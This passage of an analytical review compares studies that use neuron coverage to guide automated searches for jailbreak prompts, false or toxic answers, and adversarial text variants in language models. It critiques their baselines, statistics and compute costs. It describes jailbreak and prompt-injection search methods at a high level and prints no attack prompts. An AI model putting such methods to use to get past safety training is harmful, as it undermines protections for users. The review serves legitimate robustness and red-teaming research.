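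### How could a nearly full criterion guide the search?

IHNC gave the best results in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. This is surprising, because a criterion with more room to rise might be expected to guide generation better, and IHNC had very little. In the experiment on question categories, IHNC was between 0.91 and 0.996 for suites of 1,000 prompts on LLaMA2-7B. On the same suites, KMAC (based on the mean of the attention outputs) was below 0.10 and ITNC (based on the top-ranked neurons) was at most 0.32.

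One explanation is that a prompt needs to activate only one new neuron to enter the queue. Llama's attention layers have 131,000 neurons, so a coverage of 0.996 would still leave more than 500 inactive. A search also starts with fewer than 1,000 prompts, so coverage would be lower in the early stages, when it could do the most to guide the search. When coverage is nearly full, the criterion might keep only the most unusual prompts.

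Coverage might also have helped by keeping very few prompts. In the algorithm as Xie and colleagues wrote it, the program removes each seed from the queue when using it and makes one variant. If few variants go back into the queue, the search mainly uses fresh seeds, but as more go back, it spends more time changing prompts it has already changed. The random version may have kept a different share of its variants, and this alone could affect the success rate. A stricter comparison would keep the same number of variants in both searches, chosen by coverage in one and at random in the other.

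A third possibility is that IHNC favored long answers, which give neurons more chances to cross the threshold and are also more likely to contain a false statement. If so, a search that kept the prompts with the longest answers might do just as well.

The paper doesn't report answer lengths or the share of variants that each search kept, so we can't tell these explanations apart. Unusual neuron activity plays a role in finding failures only in the first explanation.

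### Fuzzing with 10,000 variants

The largest experiment is by Ren and colleagues, who randomly drew 1,000 texts from a test set and generated 10,000 variants with each method, using synonym replacement, changes of tense and repetition. For classification tasks, they counted the adversarial examples among the variants. For translation and summarization, they measured the drop in BLEU, a score for how closely the model's text matches a reference text.

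The search used NC, NBC (neurons outside their training range) and SNAC (neurons above that range) as guides, which take relatively little compute. A further version kept a variant if it raised any of the three. The baseline made the same kinds of changes at random, without measuring coverage.

| Guidance | Adversarial examples in 10,000 variants | Time, classification | Drop in BLEU | Time, generation |
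|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not reported | 7.11% | Not reported |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% | 2,146 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% | 2,990 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% | 3,842 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% | 7,702 s |

Ren and colleagues give the improvement as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. In the table, using all three criteria raised the share of adversarial examples from 15.89% to 20.45%, so the first figure is correct only as percentage points. The guided search found 456 more adversarial examples, a relative increase of about 29%. No single comparison in the table gives 3.35%, either as a difference or as a relative increase, so that figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

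The gain from NC alone was 15 examples in 10,000, which could easily be chance. The gains from NBC, SNAC and the combination are too large to dismiss as chance, and with 1,000 seeds they are much less likely than the jailbreak result to depend on a few lucky starting points. But the paper doesn't report variation between runs or name the models or datasets behind these figures. The study as a whole covers models from BERT to Llama 2, so we can't tell whether guidance helped on the kind of model used in chatbots.

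### Did coverage help, or did repeated changes?

Ren and colleagues argue that coverage is a weak signal that becomes useful when a search applies it many times. The search drops changes that produce no new coverage and builds on the rest, so it gradually narrows toward texts that cause errors. They also think the three criteria measure different aspects of the model's behavior, which would explain why the combination did best.

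A simpler explanation is that the guided search could keep a changed text and change it again, while the baseline apparently changed only the original texts. After several changes, a text is further from the original and more likely to get a different label, regardless of which neurons it activates. The random search used with LeCov could also build on its earlier changes, so it was a fairer comparison in this respect.

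The differences between the criteria fit this explanation fairly well. In the earlier noise control, harmless edits raised NBC and SNAC almost as much as adversarial edits but hardly affected NC. A search guided by NBC or SNAC would therefore have kept many variants and accumulated changes, while one guided by NC would have kept few and behaved much like the baseline.

The success of the combination is also hard to attribute to three different signals. A neuron that rises above its training range for the first time counts toward both SNAC and NBC, so any variant that raises SNAC also raises NBC. The combined rule therefore amounts to keeping a variant if it raises NC or NBC. NC alone was barely better than random, yet adding it to NBC came with 230 more adversarial examples. This might be because the combined rule keeps more variants, or because results differ between runs.

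The algorithm may also keep more variants than intended. In its published form, it measures coverage once for a whole batch of variants of the same text. If one variant raises coverage, every variant in the batch that didn't cause an error goes into the queue. The code may check each variant separately.

More changes also make it harder to be sure that a text still means the same thing, and a label that changes along with the meaning isn't an error. The description doesn't explain how the program checked that the meaning was preserved after several rounds. The BLEU results are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because a correct translation of a changed sentence can match the original reference less closely.

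### Is the extra computing worthwhile?

All the searches tested the same number of variants, but calculating coverage takes time. If the times in the table are totals, the search with all three criteria found about 7.7 adversarial examples per second, and the search with NC found about 16.5. In the 265 seconds that the combined search took, the NC search could have tested about 27,000 variants and found more than twice as many adversarial examples as the combined search, if its success rate held. A search without coverage should be faster still.

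The times might instead be the extra time that coverage added to the random search. Even then, the random search would find more per second than the combination unless it took more than about 15 minutes to test its 10,000 variants. Ren and colleagues' paper, *Antidote or Placebo?*, doesn't report how long the random search took, so we can't tell whether it took that long.

A time budget is reasonable for classification, because a program can detect a failure by comparing two labels. For jailbreak prompts, judging an answer can take more effort than producing it, so a search with a higher share of successes could be worth some extra computing. The experiment with jailbreak prompts included no timings.

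Ren and colleagues didn't include programs such as TextFooler, which alter a text specifically to change the model's answer, in the fuzzing comparison. These programs would have been a stronger baseline, and the team used them to make adversarial examples for its other experiments. About 80% of the guided search's variants failed to change the answer, so a tester who only wants adversarial examples would probably do better with a program built for that purpose.

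### Comparing the three designs

| | Zhou and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Successful jailbreak | False or toxic answer | Changed label or lower BLEU |
| Seeds | 5 | Not stated | 1,000 |
| Prompts per search | 250 | Not stated | 10,000 |
| Random baseline | Picks the next prompt at random | Keeps variants at random | Changes the texts at random |
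| Repeated runs | Unclear | Not stated | No variation reported |
| Time | Not reported | Not reported | Guided searches only |
| Variety of failures | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The experiment with false and toxic answers has the best random baseline and the largest reported advantage, but it lacks the numbers needed to judge how reliable that advantage is. The fuzzing experiment is large enough to show a real difference between the searches, but it doesn't establish that coverage caused the difference. The experiment with jailbreak prompts is the most relevant to chatbot safety but provides the weakest evidence.

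The lack of information about variety is a serious problem, because variety is probably the best reason to use coverage. More varied test suites tend to have higher coverage, and Pei and colleagues were willing to accept finding fewer failures in image networks if the failures were more varied. A coverage-guided search could be valuable even if it found no more jailbreak prompts than a random search, as long as it found different kinds.

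The number of successes doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the tests found. In the jailbreak experiment, the rewrite that raised coverage most could already be a success, and the next ten prompts would then be rewordings of it, so the 32 successes might reveal only a few weaknesses. The other two algorithms reduce this problem by keeping prompts that already made the model fail out of the queue, but different seeds could still expose the same weakness.

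Testers could count how many different attack techniques succeed at least once. *AutoPI* (2026) uses a similar measure for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It calculates the share of techniques on a published list that succeed at least once, so fifty variants of one technique count only once. The paper also calls this share "coverage", but calculating it doesn't require neuron activations. Applying this measure to the three searches would show whether neuron coverage leads to a wider range of failures.

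Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the jailbreak or LeCov searches in 2025 or 2026. The fuzzing experiment is the closest later check, but its targets were changed labels and lower BLEU scores, so it doesn't test either result directly. Wei and colleagues used RACC only to choose among existing attack prompts, so their results don't show whether it could guide a search for new ones. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) uses internal activity to guide the creation of jailbreak prompts, but it follows a score from neurons linked to safety instead of trying to raise coverage.
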